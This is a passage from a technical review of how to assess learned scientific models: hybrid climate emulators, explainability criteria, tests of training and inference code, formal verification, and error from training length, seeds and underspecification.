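*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer version of NeuralGCM and compared it with seven physics-based models. With the ocean 4 degrees warmer, rainfall rose by 4.1 percent per degree in NeuralGCM and 3.4 percent in the physics-based models. The air near the surface warmed by 0.75 degrees per degree of ocean warming in NeuralGCM and 1.05 degrees in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues call the responses comparable and expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM does not simulate feedbacks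 from land, but its warming was almost 30 percent smaller than in the other models. The southern hemisphere's jet stream also moved towards the equator in NeuralGCM but towards the pole in the physics-based models.

One of NeuralGCM's errors shows how a missing input can cause errors in a learned component. In recent decades the ocean has warmed while the lower stratosphere, a layer of air above the weather, has cooled. Ozone loss and rising carbon dioxide caused most of the cooling, but neither was an input to NeuralGCM. When Chen and colleagues warmed only the ocean, the model cooled part of the stratosphere far too much. They think it had probably learned to associate a warm ocean with a cold stratosphere. The model's equations of motion were correct, but they could not fix a false association in the learned part.

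Adding the missing input is not a simple fix. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models in a common experiment that excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Because carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, a model could use it to tell the date and memorise when each El Niño occurred. Without this input, one of the models, ACE2.1, underestimated recent warming, which an earlier version with carbon dioxide as an input had captured. With only historical data, it is hard to tell whether that earlier version had learned how carbon dioxide affects temperature or only that both rose over time.

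Henn and colleagues also asked each group to run simulations with a uniformly warmed ocean. Physics-based models predict that the air over the ocean will warm about as much as the water and that land will warm more.

| Model | Physics built in | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model | Equations throughout, with fitted formulas for small-scale processes | Land warms more than ocean |
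| NeuralGCM-HRD | Equations of air motion and heat | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| DLESyM | None | Close to GFDL-CM4 |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | None | Warming, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1 | Conservation of air and water | Ocean air warms too little; land cools |
| cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 | None | Ocean air warms too little; land cools |

ACE2.1 differs from ACE2 in its inputs and training, but none of the listed changes removes the constraints on air and water. It could therefore keep exactly the right amount of both and still simulate continents that cool when the ocean warms.

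DLESyM, which uses no equations, did about as well as NeuralGCM-HRD, which weakens the results' support for hybrids. However, DLESyM's developers fill in ocean temperatures over land by interpolation and raised those values too, which may have given the network a hint that land should warm. Henn and colleagues doubt that such choices explain all the differences between models.

The experiment also has no known true answer, since nobody has observed a uniformly warmer ocean. Henn and colleagues judged the learned models by whether they agreed with physics-based ones, so even the test of extrapolation relied on physics-based models.

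### Explaining what the network learned

If a developer cannot build a physical law into a network, an assessor might be able to find out what the network has learned and check whether it makes sense. *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations* (Goode, Acquesta and colleagues at Sandia, 2024) proposes maturity levels for such explanations. The required level rises with the stakes, as in PCMM.

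| Criterion | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why use a black box (a model people cannot read directly) instead of a simpler model? | No answer needed | Partial answer | Answer | Rigorous answer |
| Explanations of single predictions and of the whole model | None | Some of either kind | Both kinds, applied and assessed | Both kinds, comprehensively applied and assessed |
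| Review | Judgement only | Informal, inside the institution | Formal, by independent colleagues | Independent, from outside the institution |
| Assumptions that the model uses scientifically reasonable relationships | The assessor relies on them | Many strong ones | Some | No significant ones |

The first criterion is useful even without any explanation method, because it makes the developer compare the network with something simpler.

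The levels require someone to assess the explanations because, as Goode and colleagues point out, an explanation only approximates the model. One common method fits a simple formula to the network's predictions near a single input. For a pump at half load, the formula might show the temperature rising by 0.3 degrees for each extra percent of load. Near full load the network's predictions might rise three times as fast, and a user who applied the formula there would misjudge what the network predicts, even if its predictions were accurate. An assessor therefore has to measure how closely the explanation matches the network, and over what range. In 2024 Goode and colleagues found little emphasis on such assessment and no agreed standards for explainability. Their 2025 poster, *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, reports slowly growing interest in assessing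 explanations. Until there are accepted methods, two assessors could easily disagree about whether a model has reached level 2.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the network. As Aldieri and colleagues also object, it does not show when a prediction is unacceptably wrong. An explanation is more useful when the engineer already knows the relevant physical law and can compare the two. For example, the heat from a motor's windings should rise with roughly the square of the current, so an explanation that shows a different relationship is a warning.

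### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

An assessor who skips explanations could be misled by very accurate predictions, because a network may make them without having learned the underlying law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether accurate predictions show that a network has learned the law, using planets, where the law is known. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

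They then trained the network further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For our solar system, the network predicted the forces poorly even after it had seen 1 percent of the true ones. The researchers next gave it forces from 10,000 solar systems. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to describe its predictions on five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

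The force test is harsh in one respect. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit, so the network could learn very little about it from the positions. This may explain part of the failure. But Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on 100 small tasks based on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and it often treated very different orbits alike and similar orbits differently. Networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the wrong board, though one with the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned little beyond what their training task required.

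*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the design of the network affects which description it learns. The researchers used exact coordinates instead of dividing space into numbered bins, and added noise in training so that small errors would not grow. When the network could see the last 100 positions, its internal values closely matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse, as in Kepler's description of the planets. When it could see only the last two, those values closely matched the gravitational force.

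The researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current and previous ones, so they had in effect supplied part of the law themselves. They also gave every simulated sun the same mass. Two positions are not enough to work out a sun's mass, so the network would miscalculate the force around a heavier star.

The network that tracked the ellipse predicted familiar orbits more accurately than the one that tracked the force, so a developer who chose by test error would have picked it. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on unfamiliar orbits, but they did not test this. Their method for reading the network's internal values also requires the researcher to know in advance which quantity to look for.

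### Extrapolating without a known law

Of these substitutes, a hybrid model comes closest to physics in supporting extrapolation, but only for the part that its equations cover. The equations of air motion hold in a warmer climate, so they limit how far the learned part can push a simulation off course. The learned part still depends on its data. Conventional climate models share this weakness to some extent, because they use fitted formulas for clouds and other small processes. An assessor should grade the parts separately, checking which processes are modeled with tested laws, which are fitted to data, and how far the fitted ones have to extrapolate. Hard constraints deserve credit for the quantities they fix, and explanations deserve credit for the faults they help an expert find, but neither gives much reason to trust the rest of a prediction in new conditions.

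For many uses of machine learning, there are hardly any laws to build in. Testers can check whether objects in a video model fall and collide as they should, but they have no comparable test for how people will react to a new tax or a rumour. The epidemic model can conserve the number of people, but that rule does not determine how many will stay at home when they are ill. This depends on sick pay, trust in the government and what the neighbours do, and a network that learned it from one epidemic may be wrong about the next.

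Silent inputs are common in data about people. If a shop has never changed its prices, its sales records contain no information about how customers would respond to an increase, however many records there are. The shop can find out by raising prices for a random group of customers, but a government cannot cause a pandemic as an experiment. People also react to predictions. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be empty and sends many drivers there, the road fills up. Using a model of a planet's orbit does not change the orbit, so the model stays as accurate as it was before.

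Experts can write down causal models of behaviour for others to audit, but the hypotheses in those models have survived far fewer tests than conservation of mass. Where laws are this weak, it is sounder to certify the model only for cases like those in its test data and to widen the permitted use as more varied test data arrive. Aldieri and colleagues recommend this approach for learned predictors in medicine.

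## Checking the training and inference code

An assessor who relies on test data also relies on the software that produced the predictions. A learned model needs training code to adjust its parameters and inference code to run the finished model on new inputs. A bug in either can make the predictions wrong, however good the data are.

### Inventing the answer first

Simulation developers often check their code with the method of manufactured solutions. Realistic equations seldom have a known exact solution, so the developer chooses a solution and works out which problem it solves. Suppose a code calculates the steady temperature u along a rod from the heat f supplied at each point, using the equation −u″ = f, where u″ is the second derivative of u. The developer picks u = sin(x), with x running from 0 to π. The second derivative of sin(x) is −sin(x), so f must also be sin(x). The developer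 runs the code with that heat supply and checks the temperature it calculates at the middle of the rod, where the exact answer is 1.

| Grid spacing | Correct code | Error | Code with a sign error | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π/8 | 1.0130 | 0.0130 | −1.0130 | 2.0130 |
| π/16 | 1.0032 | 0.0032 | −1.0032 | 2.0032 |
| π/32 | 1.0008 | 0.0008 | −1.0008 | 2.0008 |

The correct version passes because its error falls to about a quarter at each refinement step, as it should for a second-order method. In the faulty version, heating the rod makes it colder. Its results also converge at the expected rate, but to the wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes an audit of equation solvers that included manufactured solutions because comparing a code's runs only with each other cannot reveal such errors.

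The method can also expose a weak part of a correct code. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) describes tests of a plasma simulation framework. Some of the framework's methods were third or fourth order, but its treatment of boundaries limited the overall convergence rate to second order. The developers set the tests to run automatically after every change to the code. Rounding limits what the test can show. In *OpenSBLI* (2016), a twelfth-order method departed from its expected rate, probably because its error was already as small as the computer's arithmetic allowed.

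### Why the test seldom transfers

Developers can also test a neural network against an exact answer they have invented. *Deep Learning for Singular PDEs* (2026) does this for a network that solves differential equations, and also measures how well the network satisfies the equation at points not used in training. But a developer who finds an error of 1 percent this way usually has no theoretical rate to compare it with.

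Jakeman and colleagues note that theory does support convergence tests for Gaussian processes, which predict from similar examples and estimate their own uncertainty, and for some models built from polynomials. For other models, they still recommend running the tests and reporting the results. Random sampling error typically falls with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data should halve it. Checking whether a network follows that pattern can help its developer decide whether to change the model.

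Faulty training code can produce a plausible model. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, observe that developers tend to blame noisy data or a poor choice of model when training goes badly, so a bug can go unfixed.

A very small model is enough to show this. Suppose a developer fits y = θx to two records, (1, 2) and (3, 5). Training follows the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each parameter. Here the gradient of the mean squared error is

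(θ × 1 − 2) × 1 + (θ × 3 − 5) × 3

and it reaches zero at θ = 1.7. If a programmer forgets to multiply each error by its x, training stops at θ = 1.75 instead. The loss is 0.0625 when it could have been 0.05. With two records anyone can check the answer, but with a large network nobody knows what the loss could have been.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists ordinary bugs that leave a program running normally. One is unintended broadcasting, in which the software stretches one list of numbers to match another. If a program stores 100 predictions as a column and 100 measurements as a row, subtracting them may compare every prediction with every measurement, which gives 10,000 differences. The loss still falls during training, but it is lowest when every prediction equals the average measurement, so the pump network would learn to predict about the same temperature for every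 pump.

### Checks without a convergence rate

Jakeman and colleagues recommend testing the code with an invented model instead of an invented answer. The developer gives a network random parameters, feeds it inputs and records its outputs. The developer then trains a second network of the same design on those records, starting from different parameters. A perfect fit must exist, because a network of that design produced the records. The developer compares the two networks on new inputs and repeats the test with other samples and random seeds. Acquesta's test with the artificial epidemic was of this kind.

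When one neural network is trained to reproduce another, it is safer to compare their predictions than their parameters, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but not the output. If the second network does badly, the cause may be a bug or an optimiser that settled on a mediocre solution. To tell which, the developer can start the second network at the first one's parameters. Without added noise or extra penalty terms, the loss should then be zero apart from rounding, and training should leave the parameters unchanged.

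A gradient check compares the gradient in the training code with a slow, simple estimate. The developer moves one parameter slightly up and slightly down and measures the loss each time:

gradient ≈ (L(θ + h) − L(θ − h)) / 2h

For the two records above, at θ = 2 and h = 0.01, the losses are 0.5305 and 0.4705, so the estimate is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. The correct formula also gives 3, and the faulty one gives 1. Checking each parameter takes two runs of the model, so developers usually check a random selection. They also have to choose h carefully, because rounding error obscures the difference if h is tiny and the estimate is inaccurate if h is large. The same comparison works for other hand-derived formulas. Selsam and colleagues imagine a developer who simplifies an integral, gets one sign wrong, and finds out only by comparing the formula with an estimate from random samples.

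Another quick check is to train on a tiny dataset. A network with thousands of parameters should be able to memorise ten records and bring the loss close to zero. The network with the broadcasting bug cannot do this because it predicts the same temperature for all ten.

Invariance tests change something that should not affect the output. A program should predict the same temperature for a pump whether it processes that pump alone or together with 31 others. If a network forecasts each hour from earlier readings, changing the reading for Friday should not alter its forecast for Thursday. If it does, the network has access to future readings during training, and its excellent test scores will not carry over to live data. These tests suit properties that the developer built in. If a network instead learned from examples that rotating an orbit rotates the forces, it will follow that rule only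 approximately, and a small violation does not indicate a bug.

| Bug | Recovering a known model | Gradient check | Tiny dataset | Invariance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loss compares every prediction with every measurement | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| The gradient lacks a factor | Sometimes finds it | Finds it | Sometimes finds it | Misses it |
| The program pairs records with the wrong temperatures | Finds it only if the artificial data pass through the same loading code | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
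| The network can see later readings | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it |

The gradient check misses the broadcasting bug because the code correctly computes the gradient of the wrong loss. Fitting a tiny dataset doesn't reveal mismatched records because a network can memorise ten wrong temperatures as easily as ten right ones. Training on data from a known model doesn't reveal that the network has access to future inputs, because the network that generated the data had the same fault. An assessor should therefore ask which checks the developer ran, since each one misses common bugs.

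Conventional software tests still matter for the code around the model. Jakeman and colleagues recommend static analysis, which examines code without running it, so it also checks branches that no test runs. They warn that the share of code covered by tests means less for learned models, because each training run produces new decision logic. Booking.com's rule that tests must cover 80 percent of the code therefore applies to the surrounding program but hardly at all to what the model learned.

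Inference code needs its own tests because it may be a different program from the training code. George and colleagues describe how developers convert a trained network to another format before running or analysing it. A converter that records one run of the network may omit steps that the run did not use. Comparing the two versions' outputs on the same inputs will catch many such faults, but rare ones are hard to find this way. If a bug affects one input in a million, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95 percent chance of triggering it. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a technique for which the work required grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. Its example comes from the code that selects a language model's K most probable next words.

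### Repeating a run

Repeating a training run tests whether the developer's records are complete. Jakeman and colleagues want those records to include the code, data, trained parameters, software versions, computing requirements and every training setting. Their advice to vary the random seed implies that the seed should be recorded too. If someone else can use these records to produce the same model, nothing important is missing. The rerun will also repeat any bugs, so its success is not evidence that the code is correct.

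Even with complete records, two runs may differ because computers round numbers, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and George and colleagues note that the order of some of these additions can vary between runs. The resulting small differences in the gradient can grow over thousands of training steps.

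Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect on inference in 2025. They sent one question 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open language model, set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens before they began to diverge. The server processed requests in batches whose size depended on how busy it was, and the batch size changed the order of the arithmetic. After the researchers rewrote the code so that batch size no longer affected that order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

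The invariance test that runs a pump alone and then in a batch of 32 needs a tolerance for rounding error. The developer should set it from the size of that error before running the test, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can hide a real bug. Where exact repetition matters, developers can make the code add numbers in a fixed order, which usually makes it slower. The test does not measure how much models differ when they start from different random seeds.

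### Proving the code correct

A formal proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions, not just the inputs that somebody has tested. The developer writes a precise statement of what the code should do and a proof that it does so, and a small program checks each step of the proof.

Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, an early machine learning system of this kind, in the proof assistant Lean. They introduce the approach with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), whose gradient is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). In their example, a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ) by mistake. A single test at x = 0 would miss the error because both formulas equal one half there. When the programmer tries to prove the code correct, Lean reduces the task to showing that the two formulas are equal for every x. The proof fails at this step because the formulas differ, and the step contains the correct formula.

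Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that include random steps, where the program can only estimate the gradient from samples. Under the theorem, these estimates are right on average if the network meets certain conditions, such as having gradients where the method needs them. While proving a faster version of the code correct, the researchers found two mistakes in it, even though the code was short and simple. Each training pass through the data took only 7 percent longer than in TensorFlow, a standard tool, on the same two processor cores.

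The theorem treats numbers as exact, but the running program rounded them. The program also multiplied matrices with Eigen, an ordinary library that nobody had proved to match the definitions in the proof. The 2026 system TorchLean covers many more kinds of network but has similar limits. George and colleagues prove that its gradient calculation is correct in exact arithmetic for a supported set of operations. They define 32-bit rounding precisely within Lean, but leave the GPU code outside the proof and explicitly assume that it matches the definitions.

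Modelling rounding exactly can be very slow. When George and colleagues refined a neural controller, a network that steers a physical system, the refinement took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with an exact model of rounding in Lean. Proof is therefore more practical for the core calculations than for a whole training run, which might involve billions of them.

AI has recently made proofs about ordinary software much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash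 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks.

Each proof covers one compiled test program and any input smaller than 64 megabytes. It shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the test's programmer said must hold). The proof assumes that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as a mathematical model describes. The proof doesn't rule out other bugs in the library.

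A proof of the same property would succeed for the training code that stops at 1.75 instead of 1.7, because that code never crashes. It would fail only if the test also asserted something about the result. Large neural networks usually run on GPUs, which do many calculations at once and fall outside a single-threaded model. The environment these proofs cover is growing, though. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. A proof about the final machine code also doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

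As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a developer who had Claude write formal versions of a software kit, which led to 16 bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. Bugs can also be in software the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how testing a verified version of the compression library zlib turned up a memory error in Lean's own supporting software.

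One can also prove properties of the trained network itself. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson treat this as a separate stage, in which the developer turns the model's requirements into tests and mathematical properties. George and colleagues proved one such property for a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and for 318 they proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.02 would not alter the answer. The proofs cover only small changes to those 318 images.

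The learned function as a whole has no such specification, so even perfectly verified code will reproduce faults in the data, such as those from a thermometer that reads 3 degrees low. Proofs about how a whole AI system will behave have the same limit when they rely on a learned world model.

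## Training error, seed variance and underspecification

Correct code can still give an inaccurate answer if the mesh is too coarse or the training stopped too early. Solution verification estimates that error, and simulation analysts can do it using only the simulation's output.

### Three meshes and an error estimate

Suppose an analyst computes the same quantity on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last.

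| Mesh spacing | Result | Change from the previous mesh | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16 | | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.04 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The second change is a quarter of the first. Halving the spacing therefore divides the change by 2², so the order of convergence is 2:

p = log₂(0.12 / 0.03) = 2

If the pattern continues, further refinements will lower the result by 0.0075, then by about 0.0019, and so on, for a total of 0.01. Richardson extrapolation finds that total in one step:

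exact value ≈ 1.01 − 0.03 / (2² − 1) = 1.00

An analyst with only two meshes, as in the temperature example, has to assume the order of convergence, but a third mesh lets the analyst measure it. In NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on flow simulation, three meshes for an engine inlet give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The measured order is 1.79 instead of the theoretical 2, perhaps because of shock waves or an uneven mesh, and the extrapolated value is 0.9713. The tutorial multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor of 1.25, or by 3 when there are only two meshes.

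Phillips and Roy (2014) note that, even for simulations, the method is accurate only when the meshes are fine enough for the error to follow the expected pattern. Lockard, a NASA researcher, cites a 1998 review which found that the error in flow simulations often has to be as small as 0.1 percent before it follows this pattern. The estimate also measures only the distance to the exact solution of the equations, which may themselves be wrong.

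### Three parts of the error

Refining a mesh reduces the error at a rate that theory predicts. A learned model has no single setting that does this. Its error has three parts, which depend on the type of network, the data and the training.

Let R(f) be the average squared error of a model f on new inputs from the same source as the training data, and let R* be the lowest value any model could reach, given the noise in the measurements. Let f_best be the best model that the chosen type of network can represent, f_fit the one that fits the training examples best, and f_out the one that training actually produces. Then

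R(f_out) − R* = [R(f_best) − R*] + [R(f_fit) − R(f_best)] + [R(f_out) − R(f_fit)]

The brackets are the approximation error, the sampling error and the optimization error, in that order.

One can calculate all three in a very small case. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with no noise, and a developer fits a straight line to two records, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Line | What it is | Average squared error |
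|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | The best possible line | 0.0056 |
| y = x | The best fit to the two records | 0.0333 |
| y = 1.1x | The line at which training stopped | 0.0533 |

The approximation error is 0.0056, the sampling error 0.0278 and the optimization error 0.0200. If training had stopped at y = 0.9x, the total would have been 0.0200, which is lower than for the perfect fit to the records, so the optimization error would have been negative. Developers sometimes stop training early for this reason.

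The calculation works only because the true curve is known. For a real network, nobody knows f_best or f_fit, and a test score gives the sum of the three parts plus the noise. The formula also leaves out error from using the model in conditions unlike its training data.

A developer who reduces each part of the error in turn, as an analyst does with a mesh, may not see every measure of error fall. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from ACE2.5-ERA5, a successor to the climate model ACE2. Doubling the width of the network, which should reduce the approximation error, improved its weather forecasts but raised the error in its average temperature over ten years from 0.20 to 0.59 degrees.

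Longer training, which should reduce the optimization error, also had mixed effects. McGibbon and colleagues trained the model from four seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. In five-year simulations, the temperature error levelled off for all four seeds within 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. In 81-year simulations, the worst error kept growing with more training, and by epoch 120 it exceeded 1.5 degrees for two of the four seeds. The team stopped the main stage of training at epoch 40, although more training would have improved the weather forecasts.

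Optimization error can also change in jumps. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) describes a network trained three times on the flow in a narrow cooling channel. With one version of its design, two runs got stuck predicting a constant level, while the third did not. A smooth curve fitted to those results would not predict the outcome of a fourth run.

Sampling error is the most predictable of the three, since it typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. But this is a trend across many possible datasets, so the error from a developer's single dataset may not follow it. More data may also be unavailable. For example, a climate model trained on weather since 1940 can't be given another thousand years of observations.

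### Learning curves

Developers can still plot the error against the amount of data or the size of the network. Suppose the pump company trains its network on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 records and gets mean squared errors of 10.0, 7.0 and 5.5. The changes are 3.0 and 1.5, so the second is half the first, as the square-root rule predicts for four times the data. The same arithmetic as for the meshes gives the limit:

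limit ≈ 5.5 − 1.5 / (2 − 1) = 4.0

The thermometer's noise variance was 4, so the network would be close to the best possible. More records of the same kind could remove an error of about 1.5.

If a different seed had given 7.3 for the middle result, the changes would be 2.7 and 1.8, and the limit would be 1.9, which is impossible because it is below the noise. With 6.7 instead, the limit would be 4.8. A shift of 0.3 in one run can move the answer by 2.1, so an extrapolation from single runs is close to worthless. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports a dip in robot performance at 100 training demonstrations. With two seeds for each amount of data, the researchers could not tell whether the dip was real.

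A better design repeats the training at every dataset size. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) uses ten seeds at each of four sizes, from 50 to 3,200 recorded sequences. For each seed, the larger datasets contain the smaller ones, so differences between points on one curve depend less on which sequences were sampled.

The developer also has to choose the right error to plot. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, continued training a world model that a planner uses to push a block to a target. After one more epoch, the error in predicting the next step had fallen by 32 percent and the planner succeeded 4.4 percentage points more often. Over the next four epochs, the prediction error kept falling for every seed, but success did not improve. Across those 15 saved versions, the correlation between prediction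 error and success was −0.010. In another task, cutting the prediction error by 93 percent lowered success by 0.7 points, well within the noise. A learning curve for one-step error could therefore converge without showing whether the model leads to better decisions.

### Models with the same score and different behaviour

Two training runs can also produce models that have the same test score but behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions.

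D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.25 and D = 20, so both match the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 1.5 percent of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 48 percent in the second. In their experiments, the arbitrary initial guess for D determined which forecast the training produced.

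Nobody can list the equivalent solutions for a large network, so the researchers retrained the same network many times, changing only a small detail, usually the seed. They checked that the models scored nearly the same on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which probe a specific behaviour the model will need. They also checked whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test score, and whether the models differed by more than chance would explain.

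They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on a huge image collection, 30 times from the same starting point. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
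| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the spread between the ResNet-50 copies was about 24 times as large as on ordinary ones, but for altered brightness and ObjectNet it was only a few times larger. A developer could not have used ordinary scores to pick the better copies, because those scores correlated only weakly with scores on each corruption test.

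The medical results are similar but less clear-cut. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new type. Versions of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more than chance would explain on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and the researchers call that result exploratory.

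"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment that trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 separate times to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. They differed more in how closely their tendency to link professions with men or women matched US employment figures, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7.

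D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Every well-fitted model would learn to use these marks, because they predict the diagnosis in the training data. Retraining can expose a fault that only some runs have, but it would not expose this one.

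### Seeds in learned simulators and world models

Recent measurements for learned simulators range from reassuring to alarming, often for closely related models. In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions*, Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues (2025) trained ACE2 to imitate a conventional climate model. Four training runs with different seeds reached similar training and validation losses, but only three of the resulting models gave similar results in 51-year simulations. The team then kept the model with the smallest average error in the planet's radiation balance. This is a sensible way to get a good model, but the published accuracy is that of the best of four runs, so another team that trains the model once should expect worse. The comparison also covered the same years as the training data.

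McGibbon and colleagues got steadier results with ACE2.5-ERA5. Errors in average climate varied by less than 20 percent across four seeds, and all four models ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting. They conclude that seed selection is unnecessary. This holds for the training length they chose, but errors grew with longer training, which shows how close the same recipe is to instability.

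World models for control can vary far more between seeds. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained several models, each with two seeds, to predict camera images of simple machines. On a cart balancing a pole, a design that sees the last three images had an error of 2.662 with one seed and 0.253 with the other. On a swinging pendulum, the same design was the most accurate of three with one seed and the least accurate with the other, so a paper that reported a single seed could have ranked it first or last.

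Similar totals can also hide differences. *UniMatSim* (Xiang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) used four copies of a model of the forces between atoms to screen candidate materials, and 438, 438, 428 and 449 candidates passed. The two lists of 438 may not contain the same candidates, so an assessor should also ask for the overlap between the lists.

Some of the measured spread comes from the test rather than the training. Cheung and He judged each model on 50 attempts at a task, which leaves an uncertainty of 4 to 7 percentage points in any success rate. Their starting models' success rates varied by up to 26 points when only the random choices in the evaluation changed. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) varied the planner's seed for fixed trained models and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 4.7 points in one set of tests.

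A developer can separate the two by testing one model repeatedly and then testing several retrained models in the same way. If repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of 3 points and separately trained models have one of 5, training accounts for about

√(5² − 3²) = 4 points

The number of independent results about a training recipe is the number of training runs. Four models that each make 52 forecasts provide four independent results, not 208. *Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026) follows this rule by treating months and forecasts as repeated measurements within a seed.

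A few runs also give little information about rare bad ones. If the runs are independent and three have gone well, the next still has a one in four chance of being worse than all of them. A developer needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in ten.

### Errors that every run shares

Agreement between seeds measures repeatability. Suppose the error of run k on some input is

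error_k = b + d_k

where b is the part that all runs share and d_k is the part that changes with the seed. The average squared error is b² plus the variance of d_k, and the spread between runs estimates only the variance. If five runs predict 79.8, 79.9, 80.0, 80.1 and 80.2 degrees for a nearly dry pump that actually reaches 95, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the error is 15. Averaging the five runs would not help.

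Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two runs differ by 10 degrees, at least one is wrong by 5 or more, whatever the true value is. So the spread sets a minimum for the worst error among the runs, but not a maximum. Similarly, running a simulation five times on the same coarse mesh gives almost the same number each time, but every result contains the mesh error.

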